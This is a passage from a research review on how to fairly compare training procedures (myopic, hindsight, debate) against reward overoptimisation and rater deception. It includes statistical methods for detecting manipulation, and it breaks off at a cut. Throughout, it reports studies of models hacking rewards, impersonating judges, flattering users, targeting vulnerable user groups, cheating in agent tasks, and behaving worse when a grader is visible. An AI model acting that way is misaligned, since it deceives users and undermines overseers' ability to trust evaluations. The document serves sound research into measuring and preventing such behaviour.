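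Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ to produce the same gain or damage, so they advise against using KL divergence to compare different optimisation methods. They also found that a KL penalty acted like early stopping. Changing its strength changed how much KL divergence the policy reached, but not the gold score at a given divergence. They warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

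*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for overoptimisation curves in reinforcement learning also fits methods such as DPO, using GPT-4's preferences in place of gold labels. Correcting for answer length changed the trade-off but did not prevent overoptimisation, and may have made it worse.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In their theoretical model, the gold rewards of possible answers are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, and each prompt makes a random fraction $p$ of those answers relevant. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, no policy can improve the average gold reward by more than

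$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

The second term arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, and the data contain no information about the rest. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model, a law of this form explained 97–99% of the variation in gold reward.

Ten times as much data therefore lets a policy move usefully at most ln 10 ≈ 2.3 nats further. At the same KL divergence, a policy that learned from far fewer comparisons is more prone to overoptimisation. This would matter in a hindsight experiment with real people, where each rating costs more because the rater has to wait for an outcome. At a fixed budget, the hindsight policy would have fewer ratings to learn from and might start to overoptimise sooner.

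### Equal pressure by selection

Best-of-$n$ sampling has the advantage that experimenters can bound its KL divergence without any access to the model's probabilities. Rank all possible answers by score, and let $u$ be the position of the chosen answer, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Ordinary sampling makes every position equally likely, while best-of-$n$ gives position $u$ the density $nu^{n-1}$. If no answers tie, the KL divergence is

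$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\ln\!\left(nu^{n-1}\right)du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This is about 1.84 nats for $n = 16$ and 3.17 nats for $n = 64$. Gao and colleagues treat the formula as exact, but it is only an upper bound when answers can repeat or tie. If a model can answer only A or B and is equally likely to give either, a selector that always ends up with B shifts the answer distribution by only ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, however many samples it draws.

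Best-of-n selection also gains a lot of reward per nat of KL divergence. If reward is normally distributed, best-of-16 selection gains an average of 1.77 standard deviations at 1.84 nats, where Aouad and colleagues' bound allows at most 1.92. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a variant, Best-of-Poisson, that comes within 0.007 nats of the optimal trade-off between reward and KL divergence. PPO training also changes a policy in ways that do not increase reward, so a PPO policy at 3.17 nats has usually been optimised less for reward than a best-of-64 selector.

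Arcadia Alignment used selection to compare forms of debate. The solver chose from the same pool of solutions with the same $n$, whether the judge worked alone, read a critique, or read a critique and a reply. All three setups therefore have the same bound on the solver's KL divergence, which makes this the cleanest existing comparison of debate with a lone judge. The debaters' text alone cost about $500 per question. The researchers first chose questions that were usually hard for the solver, and 30 randomly selected questions later gave similar trends.

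Comparing procedures at equal selection pressure is a good first test, but a procedure that passes it may still fail in training. Selection treats each question separately, so a trick that works on one question can't be carried over to the others, as it might be in training. Kenton and colleagues suspect that judge hacking spreads this way.

### One turn and several turns

For a trained policy, calculating the exact KL divergence is usually intractable, as *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (2025) notes. Experimenters estimate it from sampled text, and in a conversation they also have to decide which text to include. If $h_t$ is everything written before the policy's turn $t$, the divergence for a whole conversation is

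$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}}) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{h_t \sim \pi}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid h_t) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}}(\cdot \mid h_t)\big)\Big]$$

Only the policy's turns add to the total KL divergence, because the user responds to a given history in the same way whichever model wrote it. A policy that diverges by 2 nats in each of two replies has a total of 4 nats, so comparing it with a one-reply policy at 4 nats means comparing two moderate changes with one large one.

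Debate complicates this further because one set of weights plays both the solver and the critic. If the solver's turn has diverged by 3 nats and the critic's by 5, the whole debate has diverged by 8 nats, but users of the finished system will interact only with the solver. The relevant figure is therefore the divergence of the solver's first answer, measured under the prompt that the developer will use after training.

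Private reasoning creates a similar problem. The divergence of the visible answer cannot exceed that of the reasoning and answer together, but it may be much smaller. To calculate it exactly, an experimenter would have to add up the probabilities of every line of reasoning that could have led to the answer. An estimate that includes the reasoning may therefore reflect changes that no rater would notice.

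### Confounds in the existing comparisons

**Myopic training.** MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning received identical supervision, but MONA does not maximise the total return, so Farquhar and colleagues call it "more or less true by definition" that its observed return is lower. The MONA policy may therefore have hacked less because it was optimising less.

Weak training probably doesn't explain the results. The MONA policy's programs improved throughout training, and in the gridworld MONA removed a hack that the agent used at first and that an undertrained policy would have kept.

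The comparison lacks a control in which ordinary training stops early. According to the appendix on the programming test, both policies had improved after 300 to 400 steps, although the ordinary policy's tests were already narrower. Strong hacking appeared after about 500 steps. An ordinary policy stopped at step 400 might look fairly similar to the MONA policy at the same step. But the MONA policy could keep improving after that, and a developer without gold tests would not know when to stop the ordinary run.

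Horizon length is not a simple measure of optimisation pressure either. Farquhar and colleagues construct a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points and an agent that looks two steps ahead loses 91. The two-step agent does worse because it takes a path whose penalty falls just beyond its horizon.

*RLHS* compared immediate and hindsight feedback using the same algorithms and the same number of preferences. Only the raters' information differed, which was the variable being tested. The paper does not report how far each policy moved from its starting model. Final satisfaction was much higher with immediate feedback, but this does not show which policy was optimised harder, because the two were trained to maximise different ratings.

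True utility declined steadily under immediate feedback and rose under hindsight feedback, so no stopping point in the immediate-feedback run would match the hindsight policy's final utility. Gentler training could have explained the benefit if utility under immediate feedback had risen before it fell, because the hindsight policy might not yet have passed its peak. The direction of the effect is therefore fairly secure, but its size depends on when each run stopped.

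The comparison with debate training is the most exposed to differences in optimisation pressure. Kenton and colleagues reduced the learning rate by a factor of four to keep the two-player game stable, and only half of each batch trained the solver's first answer. Debate also needed more steps and compute to reach its peak. Slower training alone would have delayed the baseline's fall in accuracy, but they report no baseline run at the lower learning rate.

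If both runs had the same number of steps and progress was proportional to the learning rate, the whole debate run would have made about as much progress as the first quarter of the baseline run. Soon after that first quarter, the baseline solver was impersonating the judge or critic in most of its answers, while the debate-trained solver did not do so even late in training. This is some evidence, stronger than accuracy alone provides, that the critic did more than slow the solver down.

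In the experiments with a weakened judge, a debate with a reply from the solver kept the judge reliable for longer than a debate without one. The reply may have helped the judge, or the solver's first answers may have changed more slowly. The training method picks one turn at random to improve, and that turn is the first answer only a third of the time in the longer game, compared with half in the shorter game. If both versions used the reduced learning rate, that rate cannot explain the difference between them.

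A baseline with a quarter of the learning rate and four times as many steps would largely settle whether the critic is the reason debate stays accurate for longer. A second baseline could use debate's extra compute to collect more votes from the single judge. If either baseline stayed accurate for as long as debate did, the critic would explain much less of debate's advantage.

### Checkpoints, tuning and seeds

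A policy's apparent honesty also depends on which checkpoint the experimenter tests. For the peak accuracies in their comparison, Kenton and colleagues used held-out problems to choose the best checkpoint in each run, then reported its accuracy on the same answers. Accuracy reported this way tends to be too high, especially for longer runs, which have more checkpoints to choose from. Suppose every checkpoint is truly 74% accurate and each measurement has an independent standard error of one percentage point. On average, the best of 5 checkpoints will appear about 75.2% accurate and the best of 20 about 75.9%.

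Experimenters can avoid this bias by choosing the checkpoint on one half of the held-out problems and measuring accuracy on the other half. This method still uses gold labels to choose when to stop, and a real developer may not have those labels. Experimenters should therefore also report accuracy at the final checkpoint, or at one chosen by a rule fixed in advance that uses only the proxy reward.

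The kind of hacking can also change during a run. In the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues tested the ordinary policy's summaries on a separate, frozen decision-maker. Early in training, the frozen model did almost as well as the policy itself, so the hack relied on how an ordinary model would read the summary. Later, the policy did clearly better when it made the decisions itself, which suggests that it had learned to coordinate its summaries with its decisions. An experimenter who tested only an early checkpoint would have found mostly the kind of hack that MONA does not claim to prevent.

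Tuning is harder to equalise, because inventors naturally spend more time on their own method. Debate worked only after Kenton and colleagues limited the length of critiques and balanced the game. Farquhar and colleagues chose settings under which both of their methods worked, without tuning for a particular result. This is fairer, but it does not show how well a carefully tuned baseline would do. A better rule is to give each procedure the same number of trial runs on a separate set of questions and to publish the results of every run. The baseline's trials should include a KL penalty, a lower learning rate and early stopping, because these are the simplest alternatives to a new procedure.

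Repeated training runs show how much of a difference between methods comes from chance. The two language-model tests of MONA repeated each method at least five times. The debate study had fewer runs, and its debate runs also differed in word limit or prompt. Training on verified answers had only one run. *RLHS* gives margins of about 0.02 to 0.04 around its main results, but these probably reflect variation among test scenarios, since the paper describes no repeated training runs. Testing one policy on more scenarios does not show whether a second run would produce a similar policy.

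### Usefulness has to match as well

A policy can avoid misleading anyone by refusing to answer. Suppose one policy answers 100 questions and gets 70 right, and raters accept 15 of its 30 wrong answers. Another refuses the 40 questions it is least sure about and gets 56 of the other 60 right, and raters accept two of its four wrong answers. Raters accept 13 fewer wrong answers from the second policy, but it also provides 14 fewer right answers. The first might do just as well if it refused the same number of questions.

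Hedging can have the same effect without an open refusal. If a policy ends every answer with a warning that it may be mistaken, raters may choose "unsure" more often for both right and wrong answers. This would lower the false positive rate without making raters any better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Heath's MONA agent with learned approval is an extreme example of a policy that is harmless but useless.

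Experimenters can guard against this by reporting how many right answers and how many wrong answers raters accepted per 100 questions. In the notation used for the error rates, these are $100ca$ and $100(1-c)f$. A procedure is clearly better if it lowers the second number without lowering the first. If both fall, the fair comparison is with a baseline policy that refuses the questions it is least certain about until it gives as many accepted right answers as the procedure does.

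The same applies to advice. In the shopping task, a chatbot could beat the one trained on immediate feedback just by telling every shopper to buy nothing. An experimenter would therefore need to report how many suitable purchases each chatbot led to, as well as how many unsuitable ones.

### Which procedures have met which baselines

Most studies compare one new procedure with ordinary training on the same task.

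| Procedure | Comparison | Kept equal | Left unequal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, Farquhar and colleagues | Ordinary reinforcement learning; approval based on outcomes | Starting model and task; rewards also equal in the first comparison | How much of the return training pursues, or the source of approval |
| Hindsight, *RLHS* | Immediate feedback | Algorithm and number of preferences | Raters' information and the satisfaction reached |
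| Debate, Kenton and colleagues | Judge alone; verified answers | Starting model and problems | Learning rate, share of batch, steps and compute |
| Debate by selection, Arcadia Alignment | Judge alone; solver with more thinking | Number of solutions to select from | Amount of text the judge reads |
| Vetoes, Williams and colleagues | Training without vetoes | Simulated users and algorithm | Ratings of the replies that remain |

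None of these studies compares myopic, hindsight and debate training with one another. The loan experiment with approval based on outcomes comes closest, but its flawed outcome score makes it a poor test of hindsight training. Readers also cannot rank the procedures from their separate results, because gains in mathematical accuracy and in shoppers' utility have no common scale.

### One experiment for all of them

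A larger version of the shopping task, in which only the adviser sees the product data, could test the three procedures together. Training would use true utility as a reward only in a control run. The experimenters would build four kinds of scenario, each with a different temptation:

1. **Plain lie.** The adviser can claim that a product has a feature it lacks. The shopper would discover this on first using it.
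2. **Flattering report.** After the purchase, the adviser writes a report that the shopper also rates. The shopper likes one product slightly less at first, and it is slightly worse in use, but it is much easier to praise in the report.
3. **Late fault.** The product data show plainly that an item will fail after two years. The simulated outcome covers only the first month.
4. **Obscure fault.** The data reveal a fault only through a calculation too long for a critic to explain within its word limit. The shopper would notice the fault within a week.

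Ordinary training would reward a recommendation with the shopper's immediate rating plus, in the second scenario, the later rating of the report. Myopic training would use the same ratings but reinforce each step only with that step's rating. In hindsight training, an independent simulator would show the shopper the first month of use before the shopper rates the recommendation. In debate training, a critic with access to the product data would argue against the recommendation before the shopper rates it. Hindsight and debate training would still add the report's rating to the recommendation's reward, but neither the simulator nor the critic would be used when the report is rated.

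The theories behind the procedures predict which temptations training will reinforce:

| Temptation | Ordinary | Myopic | Hindsight | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain lie | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Flattering report | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Late fault | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Obscure fault | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Each row has a different pattern, so the experiment could show both whether a procedure works and why. Myopic training matches ordinary training in three rows because those scenarios contain only one rewarded step. The predictions for the flattering report depend on the later rating being high enough to outweigh the small disadvantage at the first step. Those for debate depend on a true objection persuading the shopper more than an invented one. The experimenters should test these assumptions on the starting model, so that a failed prediction is evidence against the theory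 rather than a result of how the scenario was designed.

The first stage would use selection instead of training. For each of 100 scenarios of each kind, the starting model writes 64 recommendations, and each procedure scores all of them and keeps the one it scores highest. This requires 25,600 recommendations and 102,400 scores, plus the reports, simulations and critiques. Every procedure then has the same upper bound, 3.17 nats, on its KL divergence from the starting model. If hindsight and ordinary ratings select plain lies equally often, something is wrong with the simulator or the shopper, and there is little point in going on to training.

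The second stage would train five policies with each procedure and spend equal effort tuning each procedure. The experimenters would save checkpoints when the recommendation alone had moved by 1, 2, 4 and 8 nats under a common prompt, and record true utility, refusals and compute. They would add ordinary runs with a lower learning rate and with a KL penalty. All finished policies would then advise the same kind of shopper, who sees neither a critic nor a simulated outcome.

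Suppose the rate at which models give in to a temptation has a standard deviation of five percentage points across runs of the same procedure. With five runs per procedure, the standard error of the difference between two procedures is about 3.2 points, so the experiment could reliably detect differences of roughly nine points or more. The changes predicted in the table go in opposite directions, so the differences should be larger than that if training runs long enough.

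Comparing the curves settles whether debate has only slowed the training down. It has if the ordinary policy with a low learning rate misleads as few shoppers as the debate-trained policy at every level of true utility. If the debate-trained policy misleads fewer shoppers at the same utility, and still does at 8 nats, gentler training cannot explain the difference.

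## How far results carry from test tasks to real raters

Even a perfectly fair comparison of training procedures would only show which one works best in that experiment. A developer also wants to know whether the result has external validity, meaning that it holds for other tasks and other raters. For these testbeds, external validity depends on four questions:

1. Does the task resemble the work for which developers need human approval?
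2. Do the raters resemble the people who will give that approval, in what they know, how long they have and what they want?
3. Do real raters have the weakness that the policy exploits, or did the experimenters create it?
4. Does the training resemble what developers do, including the model, the source of reward and the optimisation pressure?

Few experiments do well on all four. Wen and colleagues used human raters, but truncated inputs made their training unusual. Williams and colleagues trained on a plausible kind of feedback but wrote the users' weaknesses into the prompts.

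How much a mismatch matters depends on the claim. One artificial example is enough to show that training can produce a policy that misleads raters. Predicting how often this will happen in a product requires a close match on every question. A ranking of two procedures may carry over even if the size of the difference doesn't, provided that raters are misled for the same reasons in the test task and in the product.

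### Where gold labels exist

Experimenters can count misled raters only on tasks where someone can establish the truth, but deception matters most on tasks where nobody can, because approval is then the only check on the model. In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael describes the usual workaround, called sandwiching. Experimenters choose a task that experts can do but the rater can't do alone, then measure how close a feedback method brings the rater to expert performance. They hope the same method would let experts supervise a model more capable than themselves. Sandwiching can't test whether it would, because nobody would have the correct answers to compare against.

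| Task | Source of gold labels | Main difference from the cases of most concern |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | People who read the whole passage | Anyone with enough time can find the answer |
| Programming | A full set of tests | The problem statement defines what the program should do |
| Competition mathematics | Reference answers | Each problem has one short answer |
| Shopping advice | Product data | A table contains nearly everything that matters |
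| Open conversation | Usually a model's opinion | Few differences, but the labels are the least reliable |

Programming and mathematics have reliable labels, but developers need human approval least in these areas because they can train directly on tests and reference answers. Reading comprehension is closer to a common real problem, in which someone approves a summary of documents they have not read. Shopping advice adds a decision with consequences. In open conversation, the right answer is often unclear.

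Customer service lies between shopping and open conversation, and its success labels are doubtful. Zhou and colleagues had people use an AI agent for airline and retail tasks, and a program checked whether the agent had left the database in the right state. Users rated 70.6% of the interactions that failed this check as successful, and 33% of those that passed as unsuccessful or only partly successful. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the check misses much of what users care about, and known faults in the benchmark support this. But customers can't see the database, so the agent may have misled some of those who reported success. The published figures aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

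### Lack of information, time or ability

A rater may accept a wrong answer because they lack the evidence, time or ability to evaluate it. Experimenters could distinguish these causes by first giving raters all the relevant material and then also removing the time limit. Errors that disappear after the first step came from missing information, and those that disappear only after the second came from too little time. Any that remain reflect a lack of ability, or a bias that evidence does not correct.

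Debate has succeeded most clearly when judges lack information. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues asked judges hard QuALITY questions without showing them the story. Debaters and consultants could read the story, and a tool marked quotations as verified if they matched the text.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Judge can read the story |
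|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | At least 89% (expected) |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 93% |

Debate recovered most of the accuracy that judges lost by not seeing the story. Choosing more persuasive arguments made the model judge more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) then tested whether this extends to judges who lack ability, using language models as judges on nine tasks. On reading tasks where the judge could not see the article, debate again helped all but the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, though giving the judge the article helped more. On mathematics, logic and knowledge questions, where judge and debaters had the same information, debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone. With debate, GPT-3.5 improved slightly, Gemini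 Pro 1.0 did not improve significantly and Gemma 7B did worse.

The difference makes sense because a certified quotation can settle a question for a judge who has never seen the story, but pointing out a faulty step in a proof helps only a judge who can see that the step is faulty. Later results with stronger models are more encouraging. A critic improved weak judges' verdicts in three of the five pairings Elasky and colleagues tested, and debate training kept a weaker judge reliable on competition mathematics. The 2024 result is therefore not a fixed limit, but success on reading tasks is still poor evidence that debate will work when the judge lacks ability.

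Other remedies also address only specific limitations. More time helps a hurried reader but not one without access to the source. Hindsight training gives a shopper a missing fact, such as the television's actual resolution, but would do less for an investor who sees a loss and can't tell whether bad advice or bad luck caused it.

Users of a finished system usually see only one model's answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that this has the structure of consultancy. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that in open consultancy, where the consultant picks its own answer, judges were about as convinced by wrong answers as by right ones. With an opponent present, judges caught many more wrong answers but also rejected more right ones.

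*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on people, without a source text or certified quotations. The experiment used ten scientific and technical subjects unfamiliar to most people, such as the history of supersonic airliners. About half of the participants started with a false general belief about their subject. Accuracy rose from 41% before a debate to 58% afterwards, while consultancy left it at about 50%.

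The rise is statistically significant, but 58% is far below the 88% that Khan and colleagues found. The percentages imply a group of 92 people, too few to distinguish 58% from guessing. Debate may have weakened people's false beliefs without giving all of them true ones. The judges also differed in experience. Carro and colleagues' participants each judged a single debate, whereas Khan and colleagues trained and screened their judges.

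### Model judges as stand-ins for people

Carro and colleagues ran the same debates with language models as judges. Claude Sonnet 4 had already learned many of the facts, so it started at 85% accuracy. After debate its accuracy fell to 79%, a drop that was not quite significant. They then instructed it to hold either a true or a false general belief about each subject. This lowered its starting accuracy to 52%, much closer to people's, but debate still did not help, leaving it at 51%. A model judge can therefore start with accuracy close to people's without responding to arguments as they do.

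Under the same instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 50% to 60%. An experimenter could therefore reach opposite conclusions about debate depending on which judge they chose.

Researchers often check a model judge by measuring how well it agrees with people. In *RLHS*, the simulated shopper preferred the same shop as the human majority in all ten scenarios. But a majority vote hides differences between individuals, and the scenarios were a random sample from the training set. Training also pushes a policy towards the outputs that most easily win approval, which may be unusual. Even if a judge agrees with people on 95% of ordinary outputs, the policy may learn to produce the kind on which they disagree. The paper's study of 200 shoppers is better evidence because it tested the finished policies on people. It found that the policy trained on immediate feedback did lead them to worse purchases.

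Overall agreement can also be high simply because the judge and people both recognise right answers. For deception, what matters is whether they accept the same *wrong* answers. The programming experiment by Wen and colleagues allows a rough test of this. The proxy there, a pair of simple tests, agreed with human verdicts almost as closely as people agreed with each other (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63). Let $p$ be the proxy's verdict, $h$ the rater's verdict and $g$ the gold label. With correctness held fixed, the correlation between proxy and rater is

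$$r_{ph\cdot g} = \frac{r_{ph} - r_{pg}\,r_{hg}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{pg}^2)(1-r_{hg}^2)}}$$

For these data, $r_{ph} = 0.59$ and $r_{hg} = 0.49$. If both figures cover the same programs, the result is at least 0.38, whatever the correlation $r_{pg}$ between proxy and gold label. Correct programs always pass the proxy's tests, so this remaining correlation comes entirely from wrong programs. Raters were therefore more likely to accept a wrong program if it passed the two simple tests. A shared weakness like this can let an exploit that works on the proxy also work on people. The calculation covers only programming, so it does not show whether the reward models for the reading task shared raters' weaknesses.

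### Simulated users as stand-ins for people

A simulated user has to both judge and behave like a person, and it may do only one. *AutoSim* (2026) examined a simulated search user that agreed with the US standards agency NIST about which results were relevant. The simulated user's messages averaged 37.5 words, compared with 12.8 for real users. Changing the prompt did not help much, as a classifier could still easily tell the simulated messages from real ones.

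The mismatch also varies between groups of people. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulation underestimated an AI agent's performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. It was least accurate for speakers of African American and Indian English. A testbed built on simulated users could therefore miss a form of manipulation that works mainly on one group.

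A more directly relevant question is whether *training* against simulated users carries over to people. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small assistant with the same reward judges but different simulated users. One simulator was a language model told to play a user, as in Williams and colleagues' experiments. Another was the same model fine-tuned on what real users had written to chatbots. Then 283 people compared the assistants on writing tasks.

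| Simulated user in training | Score with the role-playing user, out of 100 | How often people preferred it to the untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.5 | – |
| Role-playing model | 88.5 | 50.6% |
| Model fine-tuned on real messages | 88.7 | 58.1% |

Training with the role-playing user raised the assistant's score by 20 points, but people liked the assistant no better than before. The study did not measure deception, but the same problem could affect tests of deception in two ways. Tricks that a policy learns on role-playing users may fail on people, in which case the testbed overestimates the danger. Or a remedy that works on role-playing users may not stop a policy from using tricks that work only on people.

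Suh and colleagues suggest an easy check, which is to test each assistant with simulated users that were not used in its training. When they tested with the fine-tuned simulator, the assistant trained on role-playing users scored 72.9 and the one trained on that simulator scored 82.5. Researchers could run the same check on Williams and colleagues' policies. If a policy manipulated only the simulator it was trained with, its manipulation would probably not work on people either.

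Fine-tuning on real messages does not always make a simulator more realistic. UserLM-8B, which was trained on the same collection of conversations, scored 62 out of 100 on Zhou and colleagues' index of how closely simulators resemble people, below many models that were only prompted. The AI agent also succeeded less often with UserLM-8B than with people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the simulator's limited ability to follow complex role-playing instructions. A simulator that suits open-ended writing may therefore play a customer poorly, so experimenters need to validate it on the task they want to study.

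### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI's withdrawal of its sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025 is the best-documented case from an actual product. It involved real users and conversations and commercial training, so most doubts about artificial testbeds don't apply to it. But it lacks the gold labels and control runs that make those testbeds informative.

OpenAI says that each change in the update had looked beneficial when tested separately. It then gave the combined model to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares reactions to two versions, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers had doubts, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users. Two days later, it could see that the model was misbehaving.

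OpenAI says that user feedback can favour agreeable responses, and that the reward based on it probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. Approval is also a poor test of a model trained on approval. In this case, the A/B test relied on the same kind of reaction that training had rewarded, so a good result could have meant either that the model had become more helpful or that it had just become more pleasing.

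In its shorter first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. The reasoning behind hindsight training is similar, but OpenAI reported no experiment showing that longer-term feedback would have prevented the problem.

The case is less informative about paid raters, who usually judge replies to other people's messages. The flattery is not aimed at them, and they may have instructions to penalise it. But they also know less about the user's circumstances and don't live with the consequences of the advice. Some of OpenAI's expert testers sensed that something was wrong while ordinary users approved, which is weak evidence that professionals are harder to win over with flattery, though they may be no harder to fool with a false quotation. OpenAI does not say how much of its main reward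 signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, came from paid raters.

OpenAI could test this by showing paid raters replies from the withdrawn model and its predecessor to the same messages, without saying which was which. If the raters also preferred the withdrawn model's replies, the problem would extend to ordinary RLHF. If they preferred the earlier model's, that would suggest that using paid raters gives some protection against sycophancy, though not necessarily against errors that are hard to spot.

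## What would show that a procedure has removed manipulation

If one measured rate of rater manipulation falls after a developer tries a new procedure, it could mean that manipulation became rarer, that it changed form, that it moved to cases the test does not sample, or that the incentive for it is gone.

### Evidence for each claim

To show that a procedure made manipulation rarer, an experimenter needs to run the same test before and after it, with enough trials to detect the change. Gray Swan, an AI security startup, measured how often AI agents cheat in 25 scenarios. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* gives the lowest rate as 0.8%, for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. An experimenter would need about 5,800 trials of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a further fall to 0.4%. Even at a rate of 0.8%, an agent that meets 200 independent opportunities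 to cheat has an 80% chance of cheating at least once.

Counting one known tactic can't show whether manipulation changed form. When Williams and colleagues added a veto to booking assistance, the policy switched from inventing bookings to discouraging customers from booking, so a count of invented bookings would have suggested complete success. The experimenter also has to find out how the policy gets approval after the change.

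If a procedure has moved manipulation instead of removing it, the manipulation will show up only with other users, topics or settings. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment from August 2026 in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find. On alignment tests unrelated to hacking or grading, it did no worse than the regular model, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. But the researchers could get it to misbehave on the same kinds of request by telling it that it would be graded and making a grader visible.

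An experimenter can test whether the incentive is gone by comparing the rewards that the procedure gives to misleading and honest replies to the same prompts. If the misleading replies still receive higher rewards, the incentive remains, even if the policy has never written such a reply. Auditors have also begun to assess incentives and behavior separately. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), the evaluator Apollo Research is to assess whether OpenAI's training gave models an incentive to work secretly against their developers and, separately, whether the models attempted this during internal use.

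### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose a policy manipulates the 2% of users who reward it, as in Williams and colleagues' experiment, and does so in every conversation with them. The probability that a random sample of 100 conversations contains no manipulation is $0.98^{100}$, or 13%. If the policy manipulates these users in only half of their conversations, the overall rate is 1% and that probability rises to 37%.

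The same arithmetic gives an upper bound on the rate when an experimenter finds no cases in $n$ trials. At 95% confidence, the bound is the rate $p$ at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a test finds no manipulation in 100 conversations, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. With 3,000 conversations, it could still be as high as 0.1%, which would mean a thousand manipulative conversations a day for a service that handles a million.

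The rule assumes that the trials are independent random draws from the conversations that matter and that the experimenter recognises every case of manipulation. If a model judge notices only half of the manipulative replies, the bound doubles to $6/n$. If 100 conversations come from just ten users, and the policy manipulates a given user either always or never, the effective sample is ten users and the bound is 26% of users. Conversely, a judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations will report about ten cases in 1,000 for a policy that never manipulates anyone.

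If a model manipulates mainly a small minority of users, sampling that minority helps much more than sampling more users at random. A thousand random conversations include about 20 with members of a 2% minority. If none of those 20 shows manipulation, the rate within the minority could still be as high as 14%. A thousand conversations with the minority alone, again with no manipulation found, would lower that upper bound to 0.3%, but the experimenter has to know who belongs to the minority.

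### Tests that tell the claims apart

| Test | What a bad result would reveal |
|---|---|
| Raters with more time or skill than those used in training | Subtler misleading that the original raters missed |
| New kinds of rater | Manipulation that works on people the first test left out |
| Open-ended search | Tactics that nobody had thought to count |
| Paired users who differ in one trait | Targeting of particular users |
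| Continued training with the same procedure | An incentive that had not yet had time to take effect |

Expert raters should help decide which outputs are misleading, but they can't replace ordinary raters, because an answer that an expert sees through may still fool a customer. An experimenter could have experts label the outputs without a time limit, then measure how many of the misleading ones ordinary raters accept. If the raters are of a different kind from those who supplied the training feedback, the experimenter also needs their verdicts on a baseline policy. For example, if nurses accept more wrong answers than the engineers who supplied the feedback, the nurses may just find the questions harder.

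In an open-ended search, reviewers see everything the policy did, including its tool calls, and try to explain how it won approval. Paying them for each new tactic would encourage them to look beyond familiar ones. A method from Alan Turing and I. J. Good estimates how much they have missed. Suppose reviewers sort a random sample of 200 misleading outputs into 14 tactics, six of which appear only once. The estimate is that about 6/200, or 3%, of the policy's misleading outputs use a tactic not yet on the list. This covers only misleading outputs that the reviewers can recognise.

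In the paired test, the experimenter sends the same message twice with one detail of the user's background changed. Only pairs in which exactly one reply is manipulative help show whether that detail matters. If it made no difference, there would be only about a 3% chance that the manipulative reply went to the same background in all of six such pairs.

Choosing the trait is the hard part because it can be arbitrary. Williams and colleagues' policy, for example, learned to target people who owned red things. But training teaches a policy to use a cue only if the cue correlates with reward, so experimenters can search the training data for traits that predict high ratings for misleading replies. If they try many traits, some will appear to matter by chance, so they should retest those that do on new pairs.

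Continued training matters because training can favour a behaviour that is still too rare to detect. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses an equation from population genetics to predict how behaviours grow during reinforcement learning. A version of the equation for reward, with one constant fitted to a single run, predicted reward gains across 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79.

In a hypothetical example, a policy misleads users in 0.01% of conversations, and training doubles the odds every 100 steps. After 300 steps the rate is 0.08%, and a test of 1,000 conversations has a 45% chance of finding nothing. After 1,000 steps the rate is about 9%. Zhang (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, observed a similar rise in a planted behaviour. It initially appeared in at most 0.2% of tests, but after further ordinary reinforcement learning it appeared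 in 40% to 98% of tests on inputs like those in training.

A quicker test is to take a policy that already manipulates people in, for example, half of its conversations and train it with the new procedure. Training changes a behaviour fastest when the policy shows it about half the time, so the direction of change should soon be clear. Farquhar and colleagues did something similar when they used MONA to retrain an agent that always blocked the camera. Nobody appears to have published such a test for rater deception.

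### Changing what a model believes about its grader

All of these tests can fail if the policy behaves well because it believes good behaviour will score well. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured this tendency directly in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards, where the grader is the automated process that scores its outputs.

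Their method has three steps:

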